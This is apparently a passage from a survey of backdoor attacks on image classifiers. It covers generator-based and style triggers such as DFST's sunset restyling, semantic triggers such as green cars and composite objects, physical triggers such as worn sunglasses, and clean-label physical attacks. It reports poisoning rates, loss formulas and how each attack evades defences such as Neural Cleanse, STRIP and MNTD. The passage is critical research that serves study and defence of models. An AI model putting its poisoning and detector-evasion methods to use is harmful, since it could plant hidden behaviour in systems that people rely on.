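A trained generator also worked on classifiers it had not been trained with. Doan and colleagues used one to poison the training data of a new classifier, in some cases with a different architecture, and ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB was between 99.1% and 100%. They suspect this works because the generator learns something close to adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks. If so, the triggers may sometimes succeed without the backdoor. Applying them to a classifier trained on clean data would show how often, as it did for Checkerboard.

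### DFST: a style as the trigger

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, add a trigger by making pictures look as if they were taken at sunset. Their trigger generator is a CycleGAN, in which one network turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures and another turns them back. Training penalises any difference between the original picture and the one that comes back. The attacker needed only 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the classifier's training images.

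This generator, unlike LIRA's, is fully trained before the attack on the classifier begins. The attacker still has to control the classifier's training, because ordinary poisoning lets the classifier learn a simpler feature than the full trigger. In one example, the classifier had learned only that sunset pictures tend to be purplish, so a simple colour filter also activated the backdoor. ABS, a detector that reconstructs triggers from individual neurons, found that filter.

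Cheng and colleagues remove such shortcuts by a process they call detoxification:

1. Compare the network's internal responses to clean images and their sunset versions, and mark the neurons whose output rises sharply as compromised.
2. Train another network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so that they excite a compromised neuron and receive the target label.
3. Add the altered images to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the classifier.
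4. Repeat until the injector no longer finds a simple feature that works.

For an image *x* and its altered version *x′*, the injector minimises

$$-w_1\, a(x') + w_2\, d(x, x') - w_3\, \text{SSIM}(x, x') - w_4 \log p_t(x')$$

where *a* is the output of the compromised neuron, *d* is the change in the other neurons of its layer, *p_t* is the probability of the target label, and the *w*s are weights. The result is an image that contains the shortcut and little else. The correct label then teaches the classifier that the shortcut alone means nothing, as the cross-trigger mode does for borrowed triggers.

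After the initial poisoning, the attack success rate was between 97.8% and 99.9% for six classifiers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 99.0% on ImageNet, and 85.2% and 92.0% for two face-recognition models. Each rate was measured on 200 test images. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points on faces and by less than one point elsewhere. Detoxification changed these rates only slightly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

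The sunset style changes the picture substantially. Clean classifiers recognised between 55% and 88% of the restyled images. On ImageNet they recognised 65%, compared with 91.2% of the originals. Cheng and colleagues attributed the drop to the lack of sunset pictures in the classifiers' training data.

### What a varying trigger costs

Varying the trigger costs the attacker access or computing time, and usually both:

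| Attack | What the trigger depends on | Access the attacker needs | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Backdoor | Chance | Training data only | No extra network |
| BaN and c-BaN | Chance, and for c-BaN the label | Training control, or a generator trained elsewhere | Joint training |
| ISSBA | Image and string | Training data only | 3.7 to 7.6 hours for the encoder |
| Input-Aware | Image | Training control | About 600 passes through the data |
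| LIRA | Image | Training control | Joint training |
| Marksman | Image and label | Training control, or a generator trained elsewhere | Joint training |
| DFST | Image | Training control | About 6 to 9 hours in total |

The attacker spends this time only once. Making a single trigger afterwards takes about 0.2 seconds with ISSBA and a few thousandths of a second with the Input-Aware attack.

The attacker may also have to poison more images. For c-BaN on MNIST, Salem and colleagues had to add triggers to 30% of the training data to make the backdoor fully reliable. When they used a generator already trained on CIFAR-10, about 10% was enough.

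Another drawback of triggers computed from the image is that the attacker must be able to alter the digital file between the camera and the classifier, because the generator takes the finished picture as input. By contrast, Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker could print one of their random patches and attach it to an object in advance.

### Which defences fail, and why

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that works on every image. If each trigger works only on its own image, such a pattern may not exist, and the search found none in Nguyen and Tran's models.

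Neural Cleanse also missed Salem and colleagues' random patches, but probably for another reason. Any one of those patches, in the right place, works on every image, so a shared pattern does exist. In the tested models, however, every label was a target, so none could stand out. Salem and colleagues mention both explanations, and their test can't separate them. The same doubt applies to Marksman, which also evaded Neural Cleanse with every label as a target.

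Image-dependent triggers evade STRIP more easily than random ones. Blending another picture into an Input-Aware image changes its content, so the trigger no longer matches and the predictions vary as they do for a clean image. A random patch doesn't depend on the image's content, so blending can't cause this mismatch. To get c-BaN past STRIP, Salem and colleagues had to train with patches at half strength and, on MNIST, move them to the middle of the image. Even with these changes, the attack worked for only some of the target labels.

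Grad-CAM heatmaps for the Input-Aware attack spread over the picture because the network has to use both the trigger and the content. For the random patches, the heatmaps still centred on the patch. Februus is a defence that locates a patch with Grad-CAM, removes it and fills in the gap, but it lowered the ASR of random patches only to between 72% and 82%, compared with 0.25% for a fixed patch.

Pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean images, since these may serve only the backdoor. With 20% of the neurons removed, ISSBA's ASR stayed above 95%, while that of a faint fixed patch fell below 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that a few separate neurons are enough to recognise a fixed pattern, whereas a varying trigger requires more.

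### Defences that need no shared pattern

Some defences, such as MNTD, don't depend on finding a common pattern. MNTD trains a second classifier, or detector, on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. In Salem and colleagues' tests, 98% of these detectors flagged the Random Backdoor and c-BaN models, and 74% flagged the BaN model. But when they trained c-BaN against a copy of the detector, only one of fifty detectors still flagged it, and ASR and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

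Salem and colleagues also tried cleaning every incoming image with an autoencoder. On MNIST, this stopped c-BaN and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.8% and ASR by only 25%.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) computes Gram matrices for each image, which record how strongly pairs of the network's internal features respond together, and looks for images whose matrices deviate from those of clean images. The pixel changes may differ from image to image, but they all have to make the network predict the same label, which can disturb the usual relations between features. TeCo, one of the detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' 2025 survey, instead corrupts an incoming image in several controlled ways and checks how consistent the predictions are.

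The same survey concludes that tools for reconstructing triggers or cleaning training data work well against reusable patches but not yet against sample-specific ones. Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen methods for repairing backdoored models against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments, and found that most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

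Searching for a shared pattern can still work when the attacker has not ruled one out. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) applied trigger recovery to an ordinary LIRA model on CIFAR-10, and the true target class stood out clearly from the other nine. LIRA computes a trigger for each image, but its training does not require one image's trigger to fail on other images.

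## Natural features as triggers

A semantic trigger is a feature with an ordinary visual meaning, such as a smile or the colour of a car. A camera can record it directly, whereas most triggers require someone to alter the image file. The attacker doesn't have to hide the trigger, because a green car doesn't look suspicious. But other people's photos of green cars can also activate the backdoor, and the attacker can't prevent this.

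### What counts as a semantic trigger

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) defines a semantic backdoor as one that makes the model give the attacker's label to unmodified digital images. The definition used here is slightly broader and requires only that the feature have an ordinary meaning. A green car and a natural smile meet both definitions, while a smile that a phone app paints onto a face meets only the broader one. Two familiar objects in one picture, such as a person and an umbrella, can also count, but then the trigger is the combination.

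Sunglasses pasted in digitally are harder to classify as either a natural feature or a patch. If the attacker pastes the same picture of sunglasses into every training image, the network may learn those exact pixels, as it would learn a patch. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, make this point about faces. If the trigger is one frontal photograph of a person, that person's profile may not activate the backdoor. The sunglasses are a natural trigger if a different pair at a different angle also activates the backdoor in the trained model, and a patch if only the pasted picture does.

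### The same behaviour without an attacker

Classifiers also learn misleading rules by accident. If nearly all the boats in a training set float on blue water, the network may label anything on blue water a boat. This is a spurious correlation, in which a feature appears with a label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Dunnett and colleagues describe a backdoor as a spurious correlation that someone created on purpose.

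If an attacker selects photographs that are skewed in exactly the way an honest collection might be, the same training produces the same network, so only the history of the data can show whether there was an attack. Backdoor-like patterns are also common in models that nobody attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 of them in 56 models.

The label a model assigns can help distinguish a backdoor from an accidental correlation. Accidental correlations tend to reflect real-world patterns, such as boats appearing on water. Clean training data gives a model no reason to associate green cars with birds, so a model that reliably labels green cars "bird" is suspicious. An attacker could avoid this clue by choosing a more plausible label.

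### Relabelling green cars

Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a central server averages their changes. The attacker controls at least one participant, including how it trains its copy.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" used features already present in CIFAR-10 images of cars as triggers. It relabelled 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes as "bird". It didn't have to draw anything into the images, though it added random noise during training to help the network generalise.

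Relabelling can be enough because the chosen pictures share a combination of features. If green cars in CIFAR-10 are labelled "bird", the network can't lower its loss by labelling all cars "bird", because thousands of other cars keep their correct label, or by labelling everything green "bird", because green frogs keep theirs. It can still learn to label green cars "bird".

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a shared model with 100 participants, ten per round. After one round with a malicious participant, the model's success on the backdoor rose to almost 100%, and its ordinary accuracy did not change. But this result depended heavily on control of the training. The attacker put 20 trigger images in every batch of 64 and multiplied its change to the model by 100 so that the change survived the averaging. Poisoning the data alone failed in a single round, and in repeated attacks it required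 20% of the participants to match what the full attack achieved with 1%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that relabeling 30 of 50,000 images in an ordinary training set would work.

The test was also narrow, because the researchers held out only three pictures for each feature and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. *PRECAD* (2021) reused the striped wall, with 12 pictures for training and four for testing, and also expanded the four into 1,000 versions. A high score on these versions is weak evidence of how the model would classify a new car in front of a new striped wall.

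The striped wall was a more successful backdoor than the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars are closer to the honest participants' pictures, so further training is more likely to overwrite that backdoor. In their experiments, only the attacker had pictures with the chosen features. They report that the attack still works if honest participants have similar pictures, but the backdoor doesn't last as long.

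### Two objects that must appear together

In Lin and colleagues' composite attack, the trigger is a combination of two of the model's existing classes. Their CIFAR-10 model labels a picture "bird" if it contains both an airplane and an automobile. Their face-recognition model returns a third person's name when two particular people appear together.

The attacker controls the training and uses three kinds of image:

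- Normal images keep their correct labels, so an airplane alone is still "airplane" and an automobile alone is still "automobile".
- Poisoned images combine an airplane with an automobile and carry the label "bird".
- Mixed images combine two pictures of the same class, such as two frogs, and keep that class's label.

The normal images keep either object from triggering the backdoor alone. Suppose an airplane adds 4 points to the score for "airplane" and 3 to the score for "bird", while an automobile adds 4 to "automobile" and 3 to "bird". An airplane alone is classified correctly, but when both objects are present, "bird" has the highest score, with 6 points against 4 each for "airplane" and "automobile". Neither object has to be strong evidence for "bird". In real networks, however, adding scores this way is not enough. When Lin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a clean model,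 the attack succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% when they retrained the last five trainable layers.

The mixed images deal with a shortcut. CIFAR-10 objects fill most of the picture, so the researchers cut two pictures in half and joined the halves, which leaves a visible seam. If only poisoned images have a seam, the network can learn the seam and ignore the objects. The researchers tested this with ABS, the detector that reconstructs triggers from individual neurons. The last two columns show the share of clean images that the reconstructed trigger redirected:

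| Training images | Clean accuracy | ASR | ABS, reconstructed patch | ABS, reconstructed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 82.7% | – | 24% | 0% |
| Normal and poisoned | 81.2% | 98.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed and poisoned | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Normal, mixed and poisoned | 82.4% | 80.8% | 22% | 0% |

Without mixed images, the attack seems stronger, but the backdoor scanner ABS recovered a straight line resembling the seam, suggesting that the network had learned the seam as the trigger instead of the objects. Forcing the network to learn the objects lowered the attack success rate by almost 18 percentage points.

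These rates don't follow the usual definition of ASR. The CIFAR-10 figure is the share of airplane-automobile combinations that the model labelled "bird", because the images are too small to add both objects to a picture of a frog. On the same measure, the attack reached 85.6% for traffic signs and 86.3% for faces, and clean accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. When the two faces were added beside a third person's face, the rate was 81.7%. The overall success rate of 76.5% in the paper's introduction is hard to interpret, because it averages success rates on four classification tasks, one of them on text, with precision scores from three object detectors.

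Neural Cleanse missed the composite backdoors on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with anomaly indexes of 1.26 and 1.60, close to those of clean models. The backdoor reuses features of ordinary classes, so no unusually small patch can activate it. Lin and colleagues propose a defence that mixes random pairs of test images and looks for two classes that together produce a third. It identified all the backdoored CIFAR-10 models they tried, but the defender must know how the attacker combined the pictures, and the method covers only pairs. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, which uses relations between internal features, later detected the backdoor in a composite model, flagging "bird" and none of the other nine labels.

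### Expressions, filters and makeup

Many natural features of a face change from one photograph to the next. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) uses two kinds of these features as triggers, and in both cases the attacker runs the training.

The first kind of trigger is a filter from FaceApp, a phone app that can make a face look older, younger, smiling or made-up. A dating site that recognises users from their profile pictures might accept such an image. The attack makes the classifier label one chosen person's filtered photographs as someone else. The second kind is a real expression, such as a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. Sarkar and colleagues have automated border control in mind, where travellers may have to take off glasses but can still change their expressions.

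Both kinds of trigger change much of the face and look different on each person. Sarkar and colleagues chose them because the defenses Neural Cleanse and ABS had worked mainly against small, fixed triggers. The researchers measure how similar a filtered face is to the original with an image hash, a short code that stays the same when a picture's main features do. The hash doesn't measure whether a viewer would find the picture natural.

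The expression attack trains the network on expressionless faces labeled with the correct names and on faces with a chosen expression, such as a smile, all labeled with the target's name. Because the training data includes no smiling faces with correct labels, the network is likely to identify anyone who smiles as the target, and the backdoor stays hidden only where people don't smile.

MakeupAttack (2024) uses makeup as the trigger. According to Abbasi and colleagues, it applies realistic makeup with style transfer, which gives one image the look of another while keeping the first image's content.

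### Objects edited into the picture

Attackers can use image-editing models to add a natural feature to pictures that lack it. The 2023 attack VSSC is named for its trigger, which is visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible. Abbasi and colleagues describe it as automatically selecting objects that could physically be present in the scene. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then edits the object into each image. The object can look different each time, so its pixels vary more than the kind of object it is.

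*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses MGIE, an image-editing model that follows written instructions, to add black sunglasses to photographs of people. Its traffic-sign examples place a small blue cap above the sign, which is less clearly an ordinary feature. The attacker again controls some participants in federated learning and gives the edited images a false label.

An attacker could use a semantic trigger with correct labels, for example by editing sunglasses into pictures of the target class and leaving the labels alone. Abbasi and colleagues write that semantic triggers often go with correct labels, but some of their examples, such as Turner and colleagues' patches and Barni and colleagues' waves, have no everyday meaning, and the attacks on cars, combined objects and facial expressions all use false labels. As in earlier attacks with correct labels, the network can recognise the class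 without the trigger. A natural feature may also appear in other classes, which would weaken its link with the target.

A defender can't simply erase a semantic trigger from incoming images, because it is part of their content. Abbasi and colleagues recommend tracing where the training data came from and analysing what causes the model's predictions. There is little evidence on how to repair models backdoored this way. None of the nine prominent attacks listed in Dunnett and colleagues' survey uses a semantic trigger.

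### Searching public datasets for triggers

Researchers who want real objects as triggers usually have to photograph them, which takes time. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for suitable photographs in existing collections instead. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but an average picture contains 2.9 objects. If chairs often appear in pictures of dogs, cats and lamps, an attacker could relabel the pictures that contain chairs and leave the rest unchanged. The network would then train on pictures of each class both with and without the trigger.

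The trigger object should not be one of the model's classes. If "chair" is already a label, the poisoned training data gives chairs conflicting labels, and Lin and colleagues warn that accuracy on that class would fall. Their composite attack avoids this conflict because each object keeps its own label when it appears alone.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar search for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. They measured how much the outlines of each pair of objects overlapped in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and chose a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for "traffic light". Training on real photographs gave a precision score of 0.769 out of 1, slightly better than the 0.727 from artificially combined pictures. Real photographs also have no seams for the network to learn. But objects that appear together often enough to supply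 training pictures will also appear together when the model is in use.

### Common features, rare features

Suppose a trigger feature appears in 2% of 10,000 clean test images, and the backdoor fires on 95% of those 200 images, or 190 of them. If a tenth of the 190 belong to the target class anyway, the other 171 are misclassified. The model would have misclassified some of those without the backdoor, so clean accuracy falls by up to 1.7 points. The errors all carry the same label, which makes them easier to notice than scattered mistakes.

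At the same firing rate, the frequency of the feature has opposite effects on training and use:

| Share of pictures with the feature | Examples among 50,000 training images | Unintended activations among 10,000 clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 20 | About 4 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 190 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 2,850 |

A common natural feature, such as a smile, gives the attacker plenty of training examples, but it appears in so many ordinary images that using it as a trigger would ruin the model's accuracy. Rarer features, such as striped walls, seldom activate the backdoor by accident but leave the attacker with few examples.

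A common feature also needs more false labels. Suppose *n* similar training images contain the feature, and the attacker relabels *k* of them. If the network can't tell those *k* from the others, the probability *p* of the target label that minimises the loss is

$$p = \frac{k}{n}$$

Relabelling 100 of 1,000 such images would give the target label a probability of only 10%. The attacker would have to relabel more than half of them to guarantee that the target label is the most likely one. This is one reason it helped Bagdasaryan and colleagues to keep the green cars away from honest participants.

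Combining features can ease the conflict between keeping a trigger rare and having enough examples to train on. If two objects appear independently, each in 2% of pictures, they appear together in 0.04%, or four of the 10,000 test images. The attacker can still make thousands of training examples by combining pictures, as Lin and colleagues did. Real objects are rarely independent, though. People and umbrellas, for example, appear together far more often than they would by chance.

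Some attackers may want accidental activations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine a backdoor that makes cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every billboard with that advertisement would activate the backdoor, without the attacker going near the road. An attacker who wants sole control could instead choose a trigger that only he has, such as an unusual hat.

Experiments can miss the errors caused by accidental activation. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) tested the striped-wall backdoor after removing every picture with the trigger from the participants' training data and the test set, so clean accuracy on that test set can't reveal accidental activations.

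## Physical objects as triggers

A physical trigger is a real object or condition in the scene that activates the backdoor when a camera captures it, such as a smile, a green car or a pair of glasses that the attacker brings along. The attacker doesn't need access to the image file, but also can't control the exact pixels. The trigger has to work despite changes in its appearance caused by distance, angle, light, focus, partial covering and the camera's processing.

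For an object in a scene *s*, the usual condition *f(T(x))* = *t* becomes

$$f(C_e(s)) = t \quad \text{for most conditions } e$$

where *C_e* stands for everything that happens between the scene and the finished picture. Distance alone makes a large difference. Glasses that are 120 pixels wide at one metre are 40 pixels wide at three metres and cover a ninth of the area. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, describe the same problem for adversarial examples and count the lens and the image processor among the causes of distortion.

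### Pasting, rephotographing and photographing

Researchers have used three quite different tests to support claims about physical triggers:

- Software pastes a picture of the object into a photograph. The object's size and position vary only as much as the software varies them, and the light on it need not match the scene.
- A camera photographs a triggered image on a screen, as in Nguyen and Tran's test of WaNet. This adds the effects of the lens and sensor, but software has already put the trigger exactly where it belongs.
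- A camera photographs the object in the scene, as Gu and colleagues did with one Post-it note on a stop sign. Only here can the object's angle, lighting and visibility change independently of the rest of the picture.

A printed pattern is also an object in the scene, though usually a flat one. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a test with printed stickers on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit and dishes, photographed with two phones. Printing alone slightly altered the stickers' colours, edges and dimensions.

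### Chen and colleagues' glasses

Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as triggers, on the same 600,000 video frames of faces as their cartoon and noise patterns. Their "accessory injection" pastes a picture of glasses over a face, using the patch formula with a glasses-shaped mask. "Blended accessory injection" makes the glasses 80% transparent in the training images and opaque at test time.

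With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the dataset, opaque medium-sized glasses reached an ASR of about 90%. When the glasses were faint, the ASR depended more on their design. With the same number of images, purple sunglasses still exceeded 90%, but large black-framed reading glasses reached only 7.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every design they tried exceeded 90%.

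All of those glasses were digital. For the camera test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in a real pair of black sunglasses and again in a real pair of red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. They tested one person at a time and used the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses as poisons, so the network had never seen the test person's face. They also added as many as 180 faces with faint glasses edited in digitally, because they found that the attack needed both real and edited poisons.

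The results varied widely between people. With the sunglasses, two of the five reached a 100% attack success rate with 40 poisons, half of them real photographs. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons. The reading glasses worked less well, though everyone reached at least 20% with 80 poisons.

Each of these rates is based on five photographs, so 20% means one photograph worked. Even five successes out of five are weak evidence of reliability, since a trigger that works on only 55% of such photographs would produce that result about one time in twenty. The test shows that the backdoor can work on a new face and from difficult angles, including some where little more than the side of the glasses was visible.

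Chen and colleagues also report a 100% attack success rate with five poisoned images when the trigger is a whole photograph of a person. They tested only that photograph and copies of it with slight random noise, so they didn't test whether another photograph of the same person would work.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), using real photographs as both poisons and test images. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. The researchers took 3,205 photographs with one phone, 2,670 of which showed an object.

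The attacker controls only the data and gives the poisoned photographs a false label. The victim starts from one of three networks pretrained on faces and retrains only its last two layers. These are the results when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, averaged over all ten possible target people:

| Object | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, DenseNet | ASR, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three |
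|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Networks without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100% and an attack success rate of 10%, which suggests that this rate includes the target person's own photographs. The dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy on ResNet50 by about ten percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal, although Wenger and colleagues call the effect negligible. Sunglasses had almost no effect on clean accuracy.

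A poisoning rate of 25% is very high, and the rate within the target label was even higher. Each person had about 43 clean training photographs on average, and the attacker added about 143 poisoned ones under a single name. As a result, more than three quarters of the photographs under that name showed someone wearing the trigger.

Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker with less influence, who supplies the photographs of 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisons a quarter of those photographs. The target was one of the other 65 people. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still reached at least 97% on VGG16, while the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%.

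### Why the earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues looked at position to explain why earrings failed as triggers, since tattoos of about the same size had worked. Heatmaps similar to Grad-CAM's showed that the network relied mainly on the middle of the face, with or without the earrings.

Moving the objects around in the photographs with editing software changed their ASR. Earrings reached 99% on the face but 69% off it. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its ASR from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. Position therefore mattered more than the object. Part of the effect may come from the training method, since most of the model consisted of frozen layers from a network trained to recognise faces.

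Physical triggers also worked in a small test on nine classes of objects other than faces. With a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, both attack success rate and clean accuracy exceeded 90% once the poisoning rate reached 10%.

### Defences against worn objects

The four defences that Wenger and colleagues tested did poorly against the six objects that worked as triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the models with the dot trigger, 30% with tape and 10% with sunglasses, but none with a bandana or tattoo. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean images, caught between 11% and 41% of the photographs with a trigger. STRIP blends each input with other images, and they explain that this makes a real object hard to see, whereas the bold digital patterns in earlier tests remained visible.

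The other two defences search the training data for poisoned images. Activation Clustering groups images by the network's internal features and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones. It found about half of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures looks for images whose features deviate most from the rest of their class. It found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images, and retraining without the flagged images lowered ASR by less than 2%.

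Wenger and colleagues blame the overlap between the neurons that respond to clean photographs and those that respond to the objects. The extreme poisoning rate is another likely cause, because both methods usually treat poisoned images as a minority within their label, and here they were the large majority.

A defence can also exploit the limited number of things people wear. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that aims to name the trigger in a compromised network, for example "green sunglasses" or "red hat". The method's top five guesses included the correct trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

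### Moving, shrinking and covering the trigger

Wenger and colleagues' photographs vary in many ways at once, so they don't show which change weakens the trigger most. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) varied one property at a time. They used the face-recognition model that Liu, Ma and colleagues had released with *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. The model's trigger is an optimised square patch, which Pasquini and Böhme altered before pasting it into photographs.

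Without alterations, ASR was 89% on faces from the training set. Displacing the patch or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking the patch lowered ASR much more than enlarging it did, which suggests that a trigger is more likely to fail when too far from the camera than when too close. Sharpening had almost no effect, and raising the contrast increased ASR.

Covering the upper left or the middle of the patch lowered ASR far more than covering the same area at the lower right or around the edge. No single change that was too small to see pushed ASR below 50%.

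Pasquini and Böhme then asked eight volunteers to hold a printed copy of the patch beside their faces in front of a webcam. A red frame on the screen showed where to hold it, and the program took a picture when the position matched. For comparison, the researchers pasted the digital patch at the same place in a clean picture of each volunteer. The two versions had similar success rates as the patch moved, turned or changed size. But the network was generally less confident with the printed patch, and the size of the drop differed between people.

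This setting favoured the attacker because the frame guided each volunteer to the right position and the network had not been trained on their faces. Even the pasted patch had an ASR of nearly 100% on people who weren't in the training data.

The trigger did not cause all of the measured success. When the patch's usual position didn't overlap the face, typically because the face was small, the backdoored model gave the target label to 32% of clean photographs. With more overlap, it did so for 3% to 6%. In a second model, which estimated age, the measured attack success rate stayed above 40% even with the whole trigger covered. The original age model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning, almost all of its errors were predictions of the target label. A physical test therefore needs the same photographs without the object as a control.

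### An object that never appears in the training data

Anyone who inspects the training set in the attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Wenger and colleagues can find photographs of people in glasses under the wrong name. CLPBA, the attack in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target class, none of which contains the trigger object. At test time, the real object activates the backdoor when it appears with one chosen source class.

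The attacker controls only the data but must know the victim's network architecture and have photographs of the source class with the object. For example, employee A may want the classifier to identify him as employee B whenever he wears a certain pair of sunglasses. The altered pictures of B should have the same effect on training as photographs of A in the sunglasses would if they were labeled "B". Dao and colleagues treat this as dataset distillation, which means making a small set of images that trains a network as a larger set would.

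They test three ways to do it. Gradient matching works as in Sleeper Agent. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients from the altered pictures and the mislabelled photographs, it minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. Feature matching resembles Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack but minimises the distance between average internal features instead of matching pictures one by one:

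$$\left\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(z_j+\delta_j) \right\|^2$$

Here the *x̃*s are the photographs with the object, the *z*s are target-class pictures and the δs are the changes to those pictures. The attacker uses parameter matching to try to make one training step on the altered pictures move the weights as far as several steps on the mislabelled photographs would. The attacker repeatedly retrains several surrogate networks during the search so that they resemble the victim's network at different stages of training.

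Dao and colleagues collected 9,790 photographs of ten volunteers with seven objects, and 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. In the main tests, the attacker altered 26 to 30 pictures, a tenth of the target class and less than 0.3% of the whole set, by at most 16 levels per pixel value. The table compares the attack with two that use false labels, one with a pasted picture of the object and one with real photographs. The victim retrains either the last layer or the whole pretrained network:

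| Object | Layers retrained | ASR, pasted object | ASR, real photographs | ASR, gradient matching | ASR, feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 72.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| | All | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last | 85.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| | All | 59.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 72.6% | 89.9% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| | All | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
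| Phone | Last | 35.0% | 77.9% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| | All | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

On faces, where sunglasses always sit in the same place, the attack with correct labels (CLPBA) did about as well as mislabelled photographs. A tennis ball or phone can appear anywhere in the picture and at many sizes, and ASR was lower with these triggers. In the animal tests, only the gradient matching version of CLPBA consistently beat mislabelled photographs, although Dao and colleagues claim this for CLPBA in general. Its lead for the tennis ball with all layers retrained, 75.3% against 73.0%, is smaller than the variation between runs.

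The results in the pasted-object column qualify Wenger and colleagues' finding that real sunglasses and bandanas activated a backdoor trained on pasted ones about as often as pasted ones did. Dao and colleagues argue that their own networks memorised the pasted picture, a danger that Lin and colleagues had described for photographs of faces. The Wenger and Dao studies differ most in scale, since Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of the training data and retrained only two layers. Pasted objects may adequately replace photographs of real ones only under such conditions.

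Two choices may make CLPBA's results look better than they are. The researchers used half of the source-class photographs to make the poisons and then measured ASR on all of them. In the worst case, the phone's 61.5% combines 100% success on the photographs used to make the poisons with only 23% on the rest. The rates for sunglasses and beards are nearly perfect, so any such gap there must be small. Each row also covers only one randomly chosen pair of classes, so each face result describes one person being mistaken for one other person.

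The attacker needed to know the architecture. Poisons made with one type of network reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 2.4% on three other types. Poisons made with all four types together reached an ASR between 37.2% and 93.7% on each, but this shows only that the attacker can prepare for several known architectures.

Most of the fifteen defences that Dao and colleagues tested had little effect. Two methods for filtering training data, one of them Spectral Signatures, removed some of the poisons but often flagged many clean images too. Neural attention distillation, the repair method that failed against rotation triggers, worked well against physical objects.

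Before CLPBA, Zeng and colleagues claimed that Narcissus, which also keeps the labels correct, works in the physical world. Its trigger is a conspicuous optimised patch instead of an everyday object.

### Heat, ink and road scenes

An attacker usually can't switch off a trigger object left in the street. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses temperature as the trigger, which a thermal camera can detect but a person nearby can't see. The attack targets a detector that locates cars in thermal images, so its success rates are not comparable with those of attacks on classifiers.

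Colour patterns lose most of their detail in thermal images, where brightness depends on temperature. For their camera, the researchers fitted the relation

$$p = 0.00014221\,T^4 - 15.476$$

where *p* is the pixel value and *T* the temperature, evidently in degrees Celsius. A surface at 30 degrees has a pixel value of about 100, and one at 35 degrees about 198. A small amount of heating therefore changes the trigger's appearance considerably.

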